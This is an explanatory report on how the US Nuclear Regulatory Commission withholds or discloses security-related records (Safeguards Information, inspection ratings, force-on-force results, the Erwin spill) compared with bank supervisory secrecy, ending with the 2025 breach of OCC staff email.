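The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes its final records unless it has a legal reason to withhold them, whereas bank supervisors keep their files confidential unless a rule allows disclosure. The NRC's most important reason for withholding records is security. Since 1980, a statute has specified which security details the NRC must protect and how much harm it must expect from disclosure to do so.

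### The public file

A case now before the NRC shows how much an outsider can read. In June 2025 Global Laser Enrichment applied for a licence to build a plant near Paducah, Kentucky, that would use lasers to enrich uranium. The NRC (2026) invited challenges to the application in March. The public parts of the application are in ADAMS, the agency's online library, along with the letters between the company and the NRC. The staff's safety evaluation and environmental impact statement go there when they are ready, as do hearing transcripts, minus any passages that the law allows the NRC to withhold. The library also holds inspectors' reports on safety at operating plants.

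The documents in a licensing case make up its docket. A resident of Paducah can use the docket to follow the staff's reasoning before the NRC grants or refuses the licence, whereas a depositor cannot use a bank examination report this way, even years later.

Section 2.390 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 2.390) governs public access to the docket. The current text, in eCFR's *Public inspections, exemptions, requests for withholding*, makes final NRC records on licences, violations and rulemaking public by default. The exceptions follow FOIA's nine exemptions so closely that they include bank examination reports and maps of wells, even though a reactor regulator can seldom need to withhold either.

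### How a company claims a trade secret

If the Paducah company wants to keep what it pays a supplier confidential, it must say so when it submits the document, mark every page that contains the figures and note the reason beside them. A senior manager must also sign an affidavit that describes the specific harm that disclosure would cause. The NRC has no duty to check unmarked pages for secrets and may publish them.

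The NRC then decides whether the information really is confidential. It considers whether the company has kept it private, whether companies usually keep such information private, whether the company gave it to the NRC in confidence, and whether it is already public elsewhere.

Even if information passes this test, the NRC can still disclose it after weighing the company's competitive position against the public's right to be "fully apprised" of the basis for a decision. In principle, the NRC could publish a trade secret because it explained why a plant was safe, although the company would probably go to court first to stop it.

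Until recently the NRC also had to consider whether disclosure was likely to cause substantial competitive harm, but the current rule does not include that test. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025) reported that the agency had removed a provision on withholding confidential information in November 2025. The NRC did not ask for public comment because it regarded the changes as procedural. The Supreme Court had already rejected a similar test for FOIA's exemption 4 in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), which weakened the legal case for the NRC's test. The affidavit must still describe the harm, but the NRC no longer has to assess it before accepting that information is confidential.

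A company can ask the NRC to return a document it submitted, unless the NRC has based a decision on the document, relied on it in an open meeting or received a FOIA request for it. Without these exceptions, a company could win a licence and then withdraw the evidence that supported its application.

### Section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act

Security details follow a different route. Congress added section 147 to the Atomic Energy Act in June 1980, and its text is in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*. It orders the NRC to prohibit the unauthorised disclosure of safeguards information (SGI), which it limits to three subjects:

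- how a company guards and keeps track of special nuclear material, such as enriched uranium or plutonium;
- how it guards other radioactive material, in quantities that the NRC considers significant;
- how it guards equipment that is vital to a plant's safety, and where some of that equipment is.

The information must also specifically identify a company's "detailed" measures. The fact that a plant has armed guards is too general to qualify, but a plan showing where they are posted would.

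Even detailed information qualifies only if the NRC could reasonably expect disclosure to endanger the public or national security by making theft, diversion or sabotage significantly more likely. Embarrassment to a company and the burden of answering critics do not meet this test. The NRC must also apply "the minimum restrictions needed". Exemption 8, which covers bank examinations, has no comparable limits of its own.

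The NRC applies these tests mostly to categories of information, not to each document. When it rewrote its rules in 2008, it declared that disclosing the listed kinds of SGI could cause the harm the tests require and that its restrictions were the minimum needed. An engineer with a new alarm diagram therefore only has to check whether alarm diagrams are on the list. This is quicker and more consistent than judging each document, but nobody has to ask whether a particular diagram would help an attacker.

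The NRC may not use the Atomic Energy Act to hide the routes and quantities of nuclear shipments, though it may protect their timetables. Section 147 of the Act also does not allow it to withhold information from the congressional committees that oversee it.

Each time the NRC issues a rule or order under section 147, it must report to Congress on what it means to protect, the harm it expects from disclosure and the less restrictive alternatives. The NRC also had to report every quarter on how it was applying its rules, but that duty lapsed in May 2000. When the NRC responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 by extending SGI to many more companies and kinds of information, Congress still received a justification for each new rule but no longer received regular reports on how the NRC was applying existing ones.

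The penalties apply to anyone who breaks the rules, whether or not they hold an NRC licence. Civil fines now exceed $300,000 for each violation. A wilful breach is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, or up to 20 if the offender meant to injure the United States or help a foreign country. The offence is breaking the NRC's rules, so prosecutors do not have to show that SGI is government property. Having to show this has become a problem in cases of leaked bank information.

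### What happens to a FOIA request for SGI

If a reporter asks for a reactor's security plan, the Commission will refuse under exemption 3 of the Freedom of Information Act. The exemption applies only if the statute that protects a record leaves the agency no discretion or sets particular criteria for withholding. Section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act, which protects security plans, qualifies because it sets such criteria.

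The foreseeable-harm standard adds little here, because section 147 prohibits disclosure and contains its own harm test. The reporter can still sue under the ordinary FOIA procedure, and might argue that a document describes a guard post the plant demolished years ago, or that the NRC could release a few harmless sentences separately.

The argument is hard to win because the reporter has not read the document. Judges can read it in private, but they tend to defer to agencies' predictions about security, and the NRC knows more than a judge about what would help a saboteur.

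### What the SGI rules cover

The NRC's detailed rules on Safeguards Information (SGI) are in sections 73.21 to 73.23 of Title 10 in the eCFR. Section 73.21, *Protection of Safeguards Information*, makes anyone who produces, receives or acquires SGI responsible for protecting it. Section 73.22 lists what counts as SGI at power reactors, enrichment plants and other sites where an attack could do the most damage.

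The list of Safeguards Information (SGI) includes the complete security plan, patrol schedules, lock combinations, maps of the alarms, the number of guards, their weapons, and how long reinforcements would take to arrive. It also includes the "adversary characteristics document", which describes the attackers that a plant must be able to defeat. Some entries apply only to features that the public could not easily discern, so a fence visible from the road does not become SGI because it appears in a drawing.

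The last entry on plant security is a catch-all for engineering analyses and other site-specific details. It repeats the statute's harm test, so someone does have to consider whether disclosing this material would significantly help an attacker.

Section 73.23 sets lighter rules, known as "modified handling", where the risk is smaller, such as at research reactors with modest amounts of nuclear material. The main rules require unattended SGI to be kept in a locked security container, but modified handling allows a locked filing cabinet.

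### Who may see SGI, and how they must handle it

Access to Safeguards Information (SGI) requires a background check and a "need to know," and most readers must also give fingerprints so the FBI can check for a criminal record.

Some people are exempt from the checks because of their jobs, including members of Congress who request SGI for oversight and many federal, state and local officials involved in security planning. According to the NRC's *Protection of Safeguards Information* (2008), checking them could delay inspections or interrupt communication with emergency services. People who are exempt must still need the information.

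A company first decides for itself whether its document contains Safeguards Information (SGI). If it does, every page must carry the SGI label, and the first page must also give the name and title of the person who made the decision, the date and a warning about penalties. In correspondence with the NRC, the cover letter must mark exactly which passages are SGI, but the attachments need not. An attached 80-page security analysis can therefore carry the label on every page even if only ten pages would help an attacker, and anyone who later wants to release the other 70 must first work out which they are.

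Staff may mail Safeguards Information (SGI) in two sealed envelopes, with the label only on the inner one, so that a mail thief cannot tell which package contains it. They must normally store and process it on computers that are not connected to any network unauthorised people can use. When they destroy it, they must shred or burn it thoroughly enough that nobody can reconstruct it.

Information stops being SGI when it no longer meets the legal criteria, but the rules set no date for checking whether it still does. One exception is shipment timetables, which stop being SGI ten days after the last shipment in a series. Most other SGI is released only if somebody reviews the old document, and the reviewer must consider whether it could reveal a secret when combined with other public information. The OCC's proposal for bank records over 25 years old would at least give outsiders a date from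 which they could start asking for the records.

### What happens once a plant fixes a weakness

Section 73.22 protects any part of an inspection report that reveals an uncorrected weakness in a plant's security. Once the plant has corrected the weakness, the NRC can consider releasing the information. In banking, by contrast, a finding stays confidential even after the bank has dealt with it.

Suppose inspectors discover that a camera fails in heavy rain, and the plant replaces it. Before deciding whether to publish the finding, the NRC considers what it would reveal when combined with other findings, and how its release would affect plants with similar security systems. If those plants still use the same camera, attackers could use a report on the repaired plant to time an attack on one of the others for heavy rain. The NRC could release the finding after all the plants had replaced the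 camera, or publish an account that left out the camera's model.

More general reports of investigations may also be released after the plant has corrected the problem, unless another law protects them.

Releasing a finding after the weakness is corrected makes sense because it ties secrecy to a danger that can end. But the rule permits but does not require the NRC to release the finding, and it sets no deadline for the assessment. A weakness that a plant never corrects stays secret for as long as it remains useful to an attacker, even though it is the kind people living nearby might most want to know about.

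### SGI, classified information and other sensitive records

The Paducah application contains SGI, classified information and ordinary commercial secrets, so different people may read different parts of it.

| Type of information | Example | What a reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The company's environmental report | Nothing |
| Sensitive but not SGI | A supplier's prices | A legitimate need, and usually a promise of confidentiality |
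| SGI | The plant's guard posts | A need to know, an FBI check and a background check |
| Classified | Technical details of laser enrichment | A security clearance, a need to know and an approved place to keep the material |

Investigations for access to classified material go deeper than those for SGI. *Security restrictions*, a section of the U.S. Code, requires the government to investigate a person's "character, associations, and loyalty" before that person may see Restricted Data, the class of secrets that covers nuclear weapons and the production of their materials. An SGI check covers only whether the person is trustworthy and reliable. Outsiders also have more chance to appeal decisions about SGI. An NRC judge can overrule the staff about who needs to see it, but the judges in the Paducah case cannot reconsider whether a document should be classified.

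The records in the second row of the table are the least clearly defined. The NRC calls them "sensitive unclassified non-safeguards information" or, more recently, "controlled unclassified information". They include trade secrets, personal details, and information about a proposed plant's physical and cyber security.

Some of this security information does not qualify as SGI. But section 2.390 treats correspondence about a plant's physical protection as commercial information, even if no competitor would want it, which lets the NRC consider withholding it under exemption 4. During the 2008 rewrite, one commenter wanted some lists of the radioactive material that licensees may hold to become SGI. The NRC replied that such lists generally do not meet the definition, but that it could withhold them anyway if disclosure raised security concerns. The limits in section 147 therefore apply only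 to SGI, and officials may have another reason to withhold a document that does not qualify.

### How an outsider can contest a secret plan

People who live near a reactor may believe its security plan is inadequate. They have to read the plan to argue this, and the NRC has a procedure that can let them do so without making the plan public.

It begins when the NRC announces an opportunity for a hearing. Anyone whose interests the licence might affect has 60 days to ask to join the case and must set out specific objections, called "contentions". The Paducah notice includes an order on access to SGI, and the NRC (2026) issued another in the same month for a proposed change to the licence of the Perry reactor in Ohio. Under the Paducah order, a group that wanted to see SGI had to go through these steps:

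1. It writes to the NRC within ten days of the notice. A later request needs a good excuse.
2. It names each person who would read the SGI and explains which contention requires it. It must also show that it has the technical skill to use the information, or has hired an expert who does.
3. Each reader submits fingerprints and a background questionnaire, and the group pays $369 per person.
4. Within ten days of receiving the request, NRC staff decide whether the group is likely to qualify as a party and needs the information. They may black out passages that it does not need.
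5. Another NRC office investigates the readers. If it intends to reject one, it must first show that person the records it relied on and allow a reply.
6. The approved readers may have to sign a non-disclosure agreement or accept a protective order, which restricts what they may do with the information. They then read it at an approved site, or keep it in storage of their own that the NRC may inspect.

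A group that the staff turn down at the fourth step has five days to appeal to a judge. If a contention reaches a hearing, the judges can exclude the public while the parties discuss the protected material. The NRC publishes the transcript of a session closed to protect trade secrets if it later decides that the information should be public.

This is much more than a bank's customers can get. A depositor has no right to hire a vetted expert to read an examination report and argue that the examiners were too lenient. Litigants can sometimes obtain examination records, but usually after the bank has got into trouble.

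The procedure is still hard on outsiders. The group must explain why it needs a document it has not seen, and the NRC warns that broad requests are unlikely to succeed. A local group also has ten days to find an available expert in nuclear security, while the company already has the experts who wrote the plan. If only the company holds the SGI, the company first decides whether its opponents need to know it, though they can take the dispute to the judge.

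### What happened to the Mothers for Peace

San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a citizens' group in California, has tested this procedure more than almost anyone. It has opposed the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant since the 1970s. In 1977 an NRC appeal board ruled that the group could see relevant parts of the plant's security plan under a protective order if it found a qualified expert to evaluate them. The board took evidence on the plan in closed session in 1980. The Paducah order's requirement of technical competence originated in this dispute.

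The group had less success after September 2001. The plant's owner wanted to store spent fuel in steel and concrete casks on the site, and the group asked the NRC to consider how a terrorist attack on the casks would affect the environment. The NRC refused, partly because it considered a public process the wrong place to discuss sensitive security questions.

In 2006 the federal appeals court in San Francisco rejected that argument. It accepted that the NRC could keep sensitive information secret, but held that secrecy did not excuse the agency from studying the risk. The public could also give the NRC useful information without receiving any secrets.

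The NRC staff did the study in 2007. They concluded that even a severe attack would probably expose the nearest resident to less than 5 rem of radiation, the annual limit for a nuclear worker, and that the storage site would have no significant effect on the environment. The public could read the conclusion but not the attack scenarios behind it. Mothers for Peace asked for a closed hearing, in which people with the right clearance could examine the scenarios on its behalf. The NRC refused again, and in 2011 the same court upheld the refusal, finding that neither environmental law nor the Atomic Energy Act required a closed hearing on the study.

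So the group forced the NRC to study the danger but could not check how it had done so. If the staff had left out a plausible kind of attack, nobody on the group's side could have noticed. The NRC reasonably worried about letting opponents propose one attack after another, each requiring a secret study. But it had held a closed hearing about the same plant in 1980, so such a hearing was at least possible.

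The NRC also applies the 2006 ruling only in the western states that the San Francisco federal appeals court covers. Another federal appeals court disagreed with the ruling in a New Jersey case in 2009.

### From 1980 to the 2008 rule

The NRC issued its first rules on Safeguards Information (SGI) in 1981. They covered power reactors, sites with large amounts of weapons-usable material, and certain shipments. The system changed little over the next 20 years.

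After September 2001 the NRC took its whole website offline for a time and restored documents after reviewing them. It also issued orders requiring companies that already had SGI, such as reactor operators, to protect more kinds of it. Other orders required some companies to protect SGI for the first time, including some makers of equipment that contains radioactive material, who received an order in November 2003. Some of the orders created the modified-handling class.

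The Energy Policy Act of 2005 let the NRC require fingerprints from more people. Before that, it could require them for access to Safeguards Information (SGI) only through companies that operated power reactors or had applied to operate them.

The 2008 rule put most of these changes into the ordinary regulations and extended them to more applicants and suppliers. It also made uncorrected weaknesses an explicit category of SGI and clarified how outsiders could obtain SGI for a hearing. The NRC had received ten letters about its revised draft, six from industry and only one from an individual.

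### The rewrite under Executive Order 14300

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale, including by reducing unnecessary burdens in the security rules for reactors. The agency responded in June 2026 with *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal that would change how people handle Safeguards Information (SGI).

The proposal describes the existing restrictions on electronic SGI as "very restrictive". The NRC now thinks they do not fit SGI's unclassified status or the non-state attackers that plants must prepare for, though in 2008 it called its restrictions the minimum necessary. Both judgements could have been right when the NRC made them, since computer security has improved a lot. But the change suggests that a legal duty to use minimum restrictions has little effect unless somebody makes the agency review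 them, as a president who wanted to build reactors faster did in this case.

The main changes concern computers and telephones. Companies could let authorised staff view SGI on networked computers, as long as the information stayed on a protected central system and could not be saved elsewhere. Staff could also discuss SGI over commercial encrypted services that meet a federal standard, without asking the NRC to approve each one.

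These changes would help reactor designers most. The NRC wants them to plan security from the start rather than add guards and barriers to a finished design. Planning this way is awkward if every drawing has to stay on an isolated computer. But a network also lets a thief reach SGI without entering the room. The proposal relies on the security controls the government already uses for less sensitive unclassified records, which is a real reduction in protection if SGI deserves the stricter treatment it has had since 1981.

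Companies would also no longer have to send a written follow-up after notifying the NRC of the most serious or least serious kinds of security event. For an actual or expected attack, NRC inspectors would go to the site and write their own account, and for minor events they would follow up at the next routine inspection. This would avoid duplicate work, but it would also leave fewer documents that the NRC could later release information from.

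The proposal is not yet final. In February the NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) gave a target date of 23 November 2026, but by September the date had moved to 12 January 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

A separate rule on hearings may matter more to groups like Mothers for Peace. The NRC finished this reform on 30 October and aims to complete most contested cases in about a year and the simplest in roughly six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Previous hearings often took years. Hearings will begin soon after the NRC accepts a contention, without waiting for the staff to finish their technical review. In March, the NRC had proposed that participants give more of their evidence at the outset and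 that the parties have to exchange fewer documents.

Faster hearings suit an applicant that wants to start building, and they could also spare a local group years of legal bills. But a group that needs Safeguards Information (SGI) must wait for background checks before making its case. The Paducah order allows 180 days to file a proposed protective order for SGI, compared with 30 days for other sensitive records. In the fastest new hearings, the NRC intends to reach a decision before those 180 days are up.

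## Can the public judge nuclear security without seeing the weaknesses?

People who live near an American reactor can look up the results of its latest safety inspections and read the reports. They can also find out that a security inspection took place and whether inspectors found anything serious, but not what the inspectors found. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has changed how much security information it releases several times since 2001.

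### Green, white, yellow and red

The NRC rates working reactors through its Reactor Oversight Process, which dates from about 2000. The process covers seven areas, which the NRC calls cornerstones, and security is one of them. Companies report figures on their own performance every quarter, and NRC inspectors record findings. A finding is a failure to meet a requirement, or the company's own standard, that the company could have foreseen and prevented. The NRC grades each one by colour:

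- **Green**: very low significance. The company fixes the problem and the NRC takes no further action.
- **White**: low to moderate significance.
- **Yellow**: substantial significance.
- **Red**: high significance.

The NRC responds more strongly when a plant has more findings above green or more serious ones, with measures ranging from extra inspections to an order to shut down. It publishes the colours of each plant's safety findings on its website.

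Security once worked the same way. In comments to the NRC, the campaign group Union of Concerned Scientists reproduced the public chart for the third quarter of 2002 (UCS 2008). It showed the two Point Beach reactors as red for a safety finding and Vermont Yankee as yellow for a security finding. The public entry on Vermont Yankee mentioned weaknesses in the plant's "response strategy" and an NRC specialist's confirmation of the company's temporary protections. A neighbour could learn from this that the guards' plan had a substantial flaw and that the company had dealt with it at least temporarily, but an attacker would have learned very little.

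### How security left the public ratings

According to UCS, NRC staff twice considered whether the security ratings could help an attacker, once while designing the system and again after the attacks of September 2001, and both times decided that the ratings were safe to publish. The commissioners who head the agency overruled them in March 2004, telling the staff to keep rating security but to "make no information publicly available". The staff took the ratings off the website that August. The NRC's *Basis Document for Security Cornerstone of the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) gives this history.

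The NRC's public web pages, such as *Inspection Findings*, instead attribute the secrecy to the Commission's November 2004 decision on a staff paper, SECY-04-0191. That decision set the general test for sensitive power reactor records that are neither classified nor safeguards information (SGI). *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 2004) records that the staff should withhold anything that "could reasonably be expected to be useful to an adversary".

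The NRC had previously asked whether releasing a record would give a terrorist a clear and significant benefit. "Useful" is a much lower standard than either that test or the harm test Congress set for SGI. Staff slides titled *Withholding Criteria* nevertheless say that most information about reactors stayed public, including their location and general design. The NRC would withhold detailed layouts, current weaknesses and the security ratings.

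### What the NRC restored

By February 2006 the staff were telling the commissioners that the secrecy made it hard for the NRC to meet its own goal of openness. Luis Reyes, the agency's most senior staff official, set out the choices (Reyes (2006), in *Public Disclosure Options Within the Security Cornerstone of the Reactor Oversight Process*):

- keep publishing nothing;
- publish a cover letter for each security inspection, which would neither confirm nor deny that inspectors had found a deficiency;
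- publish a cover letter that says whether they found one, and in what area;
- publish the inspection reports themselves, with passages blacked out, after the plant had made permanent repairs.

The NRC staff recommended releasing letters that indicate whether inspectors found a deficiency, rather than redacted reports. Preparing redacted reports would have required about six extra full-time employees a year, compared with one for the letters, and the staff expected the redactions to leave little useful information. The Commission approved the letters in April, and the NRC (2006) said they would not describe specific problems.

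Under this plan, a letter names the plant, the date and the areas inspected, such as access control. If inspectors found a deficiency, the letter says that the company promptly corrected it or took temporary measures to compensate. A reader can't tell whether the deficiency was minor, such as a gate left open for five minutes, or serious, such as guards being unable to repel an armed attack.

The public also learns about the most dangerous weaknesses last. If the company has only temporary protection for a weakness that an attacker could exploit, the plan requires the NRC to hold the letter until it has verified a permanent repair. This precaution is sensible, but a reader who finds no letter cannot tell whether inspectors have not inspected the site or have found a serious weakness.

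The colours partly returned in July 2012. The NRC (2012) announced that its website would again show security findings for each plant, but in only two colours. Green would keep its meaning, and blue would stand for white, yellow or red. In 2008 the staff had proposed publishing the exact colours, but the NRC still keeps them secret to avoid alerting possible attackers to a plant's vulnerabilities. That reason is weaker once the company has fixed the flaw, since a yellow mark does not show what the flaw was.

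The NRC's one remaining performance indicator for security does not help much either. It measures how reliably a plant's intrusion detection systems work, and every plant scored green in both 2023 and 2024.

Some officials can see more than the public. In 2006 the NRC was sending full security inspection reports to states that host a plant and to neighbouring states within the plant's ten-mile emergency zone, so a governor's office could learn of a weakness that was kept from residents.

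### Mock attacks and how the NRC reports them

The most realistic test of a plant's security is a force-on-force inspection, a mock armed attack that each power plant must face every three years. As of 2025 it worked like this:

1. NRC inspectors walk around the site, count the defenders and study their positions.
2. They play out possible attacks on a model of the plant.
3. With help from serving members of US Special Operations Command, they write attack scenarios aimed at the weaknesses they suspect.
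4. A mock attack force carries out the scenarios, usually in two exercises, with simulated weapons and explosives. One group of guards fights it while another continues to protect the real plant.

The attackers try to reach a "target set", the smallest combination of equipment whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. The NRC rates each exercise "effective" if the guards carried out their approved plan successfully, "marginal" if they lost part but not all of the target set before stopping the attackers, "ineffective" if they failed to show that the plan worked, and "indeterminate" if something went wrong with the exercise itself.

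The public can see how many exercises nationwide had each result, but the NRC's annual report does not name the plants that failed. From 2018 to 2025, eight exercises were ineffective, never more than two in a year. Each led to a green finding, according to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* for 2025.

A plant can therefore fail the most realistic test of its defences and still look the same on the public website as a plant with a minor lapse. The green grades may be justified, either because the guards made a narrow mistake they could correct the same day or because one failed exercise reveals less than it seems to. The public cannot check whether they are justified, because the explanation for each grade is secret.

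### The annual report and its protected half

The totals come from a report that the Energy Policy Act of 2005 requires the NRC to send to two congressional committees every year, in both classified and unclassified versions. For 2025, the public enclosure contains national totals, while a second enclosure, marked "Official Use Only", gives details of every finding. The protected material has carried other markings, and in June 2006 it contained Safeguards Information (SGI), according to the NRC's covering letter (2006).

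The public figures below also draw on the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Operating Commercial Power Reactors* for 2023 and 2024. They cover power plants and two factories that handle highly enriched uranium. The NRC grades violations at the factories by severity level rather than colour, and does the same for some violations at power plants, such as wilful ones.

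| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security inspections | 184 | 180 | 162 |
| All findings | 168 | 123 | 64 |
| Green findings | 161 | 115 | 57 |
| White, yellow or red findings | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Violations at the lowest severity level | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| More severe violations | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Force-on-force exercises completed | 35 | 38 | 33 |
| Ineffective exercises | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Between 2023 and 2025 inspections fell by 12% and findings fell by 62%. A government shutdown stopped routine inspections for six weeks in late 2025, but that explains only a small part of the fall in findings. The NRC also cites a shift towards inspections that concentrate on the largest risks. It cites large reductions in findings on cybersecurity, access control and equipment too, but that mostly describes the fall rather than explaining it.

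Inspectors began routine cybersecurity inspections of power plants in 2022. According to the detailed tables, the average inspection produced 2.9 findings in 2023, 2.1 in 2024 and 1.6 in 2025. This steady decline is consistent with companies learning to meet new requirements.

Findings at power plants on matters other than cybersecurity fell from 71 in 2023 to 65 in 2024, then to 20 in 2025. Yet inspectors completed about as many non-cybersecurity inspection procedures in 2025 (259) as in 2024 (258). The mix changed somewhat. Equipment checks, for example, fell from 34 to 15. But access control findings fell from 13 to 3, even though inspectors completed nearly as many procedures in that area (53, down from 57).

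In June 2025 the NRC told inspectors to check only the minimum number of items that each procedure requires, unless a plant was performing badly. A drop in reported problems could therefore mean that inspectors checked fewer items or that security improved. The public report does not give the number of items inspected, so readers cannot tell which.

### The uranium spill in Erwin

Secrecy about security can also hide safety problems. On 6 March 2006, about 35 litres of highly enriched uranium solution leaked at a Nuclear Fuel Services factory in Erwin, Tennessee. The company made fuel for the Navy and converted weapons-grade uranium into fuel for commercial reactors. The solution leaked from a pipe into a glovebox, a sealed cabinet that workers reach into through built-in gloves, and then onto the floor. A supervisor noticed yellow liquid running under a door into a hallway.

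If enough of the solution had collected in one place, it could have started an uncontrolled nuclear chain reaction. The NRC identified two places where this might have happened, the glovebox and an old lift shaft. It concluded that at least one worker would then probably have received enough radiation to cause acute illness or death, according to *Tenn. Nuke Accident Hidden From Public*, an Associated Press article published by CBS News. The spill closed the plant for seven months.

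None of this would have helped anyone attack the factory, but residents heard nothing for 14 months because of a policy the NRC had adopted in August 2004. The Energy Department's naval reactors office had found what it considered protected information about the company's Navy work on the NRC's website. The NRC responded with a policy, itself marked "Official Use Only", that put the same marking on every document about Nuclear Fuel Services and BWX Technologies, the two companies licensed to handle highly enriched uranium. The agency also removed more than 1,740 documents from its public archive.

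In February 2007 the NRC ordered Nuclear Fuel Services to improve its safety culture and gave the public 20 days to request a hearing. But the order had the same restrictive stamp, so the public could not read about this right, according to Physics Today's *Secrecy Shrouds Accident at Nuclear Plant* (2007), which cited a New York Times report.

The spill became public because the NRC had to report the year's most serious events to Congress. The commissioners held a special vote to let the report name the company, and the news reached local television on 8 May 2007, according to a list of press coverage in the NRC's files. At a closed meeting later that month, Commissioner Edward McGaffigan said that withholding information from terrorists was "entirely separate" from dealing with an event that could have killed a worker. Reyes agreed that the NRC had perhaps gone too far toward secrecy.

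In July the NRC reviewed its secret order and found that it could release the whole text because the order identified no current security issues (*Confirmatory Order for Program Improvements (Effective Immediately)* (2007)). The agency then gave the public a new chance to request a hearing and received six requests. On 31 August the commissioners overturned the 2004 policy. By then the NRC was withholding about 1,900 documents on the two companies. The NRC (2007) said that its staff would review and release the important ones, and in future would black out sensitive passages and publish the rest.

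The NRC had a secret to protect, and its spokesman pointed out that separating the company's Navy work from its commercial work could be difficult. But the 2004 policy applied to everything about two companies, whatever a document contained. For those companies, the NRC had effectively adopted the banking approach, in which a record is confidential because of where it comes from. The spill shows the problem with using that approach for security, since the policy gave a safety accident the same secrecy as a guard's patrol route.

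The Erwin reversal did not settle every case in which safety and security overlap. According to a complaint in the NRC's files, from 2007 the agency withheld all correspondence about flood concerns at Jocassee Dam, upstream of the Oconee nuclear plant in South Carolina. Such cases are harder than Erwin because a dam can fail by accident or be attacked. Even the person who complained thought the NRC probably had good reason to withhold the correspondence in 2007.

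### What the critics asked for

In 2008 the NRC asked the public how it could be more open about security. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, accused it of "hiding behind 9/11" (POGO's *Possible Improvements to the Level of Openness and Transparency* (2008)). UCS accepted that the NRC had to publish less after the attacks, and its criticisms were more specific than POGO's.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's annual report used to combine three years of results. One edition listed 10 findings from 66 force-on-force inspections. The Union of Concerned Scientists pointed out that a fall from 6 findings to 3 to 1 would mean something very different from a rise from 1 to 3 to 6. The commission's recent reports give figures for each year, so readers can now see the trend.

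UCS also argued that secrecy protects bad managers. It said that investors pay attention to the safety colours, which gives companies another reason to avoid bad findings and fix them quickly, and that hiding the security colours removes that pressure. The staff partly agreed in 2006, when they told the commissioners that publishing the cover letters would give companies an extra incentive to improve.

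The hardest question from UCS was why the NRC needed to keep a finding secret after a company had taken temporary measures to deal with it. Disclosure should be harmless if those measures worked, so any remaining danger might mean they were not good enough. In its internal guidance, the NRC cited the risk to other plants with the same weakness. That is a reason to withhold the technical details, but hardly a reason to withhold the colour rating of a finding at one plant.

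UCS also showed how inconsistent the secrecy could be. In December 2007 the NRC publicly asked nuclear companies five questions about whether their guards were staying alert. Exelon, a large operator, published its whole response, while the Tennessee Valley Authority withheld even its covering letter. Unless Exelon's response revealed something sensitive, the Authority withheld more than security required.

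The NRC staff accepted much of the case for openness. In *Options for Security Openness, Transparency, and Reactor Oversight Process Improvements*, Borchardt (2008) wrote that separating security from the safety ratings had brought little benefit and had kept the public from participating effectively. He proposed that the annual report name the plants with security findings and give each finding's area and colour. He thought the NRC could do this safely as long as the company had corrected or compensated for the problem. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, replied that the NRC already struck a reasonable balance. The commissioners voted in January 2009, but recent annual reports still do not name the plants.

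### Could anyone spot a weak plant or a lenient regulator?

A patient reader can identify some plants with weak security. Blue marks show which plants have serious findings, and the cover letters show which have findings year after year. Reyes conceded in 2006 that the letters would allow "rudimentary performance trending" at individual sites, but judged the risk acceptable.

But the public colours rarely distinguish one plant from another. Of the 336 security findings that the NRC graded by colour from 2023 to 2025, all but three were green. Green findings include both trivial lapses and failed mock attacks. The totals also do not show how long a plant took to fix a weakness. In the file on Silicon Valley Bank, the time the bank took to fix its weaknesses was one of the most revealing facts.

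A lenient regulator is harder still to detect, because leniency and good security both reduce the number of findings. To tell them apart, outsiders would need a measure that stays the same when the NRC changes its inspections. Force-on-force results come closest, but the NRC writes different scenarios for each plant and keeps them secret, so a pass may be much harder to earn at one plant than at another. The Federal Reserve's stress test avoids this problem by testing every bank against the same published recession scenario.

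In 2026 the NRC's commissioners approved a plan to combine 11 security inspection procedures into 4, and most changes to the oversight process took effect on 1 July. After the current three-year cycle ends in 2028, the NRC plans to stop running its own mock attacks and instead watch a single exercise that the company conducts. If failures then become rarer, outsiders will have even less chance of knowing whether the guards improved or the test became easier.

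Someone with access to the protected records could judge nuclear security. The congressional committees receive details of each finding, and the NRC's inspector general can investigate from inside the agency. But the inspector general's conclusions can also stay secret. In September 2006, the inspector general's office listed an evaluation, marked as not for public release, of how the agency protected sensitive information.

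UCS proposed letting a panel of outsiders read the protected files. The panel would include a reporter, a state official, and representatives of the industry and a public interest group. It would compare the secret annual report with the public one, then publish a letter saying whether the public version was fair and whether the NRC had good reasons for what it withheld. UCS thought that doing this for about three years would be enough. The panel could not have told the public which plants had failed, but it could have said whether it made sense for all eight failed exercises to receive green grades.

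## Can regulators keep safe the secrets they collect?

Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors collect information about the weaknesses of many firms, so one break-in at an agency can reveal what would otherwise take dozens. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) regulates more than 1,000 banks, which hold over $16 trillion in assets, according to S&P Global. Banks regularly send it reports on weaknesses in their computer security. In 2025 the OCC disclosed that intruders had been reading some of its staff's email. The intruders had access for about 21 months.

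### The break-in at the OCC

On 11 February 2025 a Microsoft security team warned the OCC about unusual activity in the agency's email system, which Microsoft hosted. A service account, normally used by software rather than a person, was interacting with employees' mailboxes. The account had an administrator's powers, and the logins came through a commercial virtual private network, which hides a user's location. The OCC confirmed the next day that the activity was unauthorised and shut the account down, according to its letter to bank chief executives that April (OCC, 2025).

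The intruders had been inside the regulators' email since about May 2023. Murphy and Bleiberg (2025), in *Hackers spied on 100 U.S. bank regulators’ emails for over a year*, reported that the intruders had access to roughly 150,000 emails in about 103 mailboxes, which belonged to senior deputy comptrollers, international banking supervisors and other staff. The intruders' identity was still unclear in mid-April 2025.

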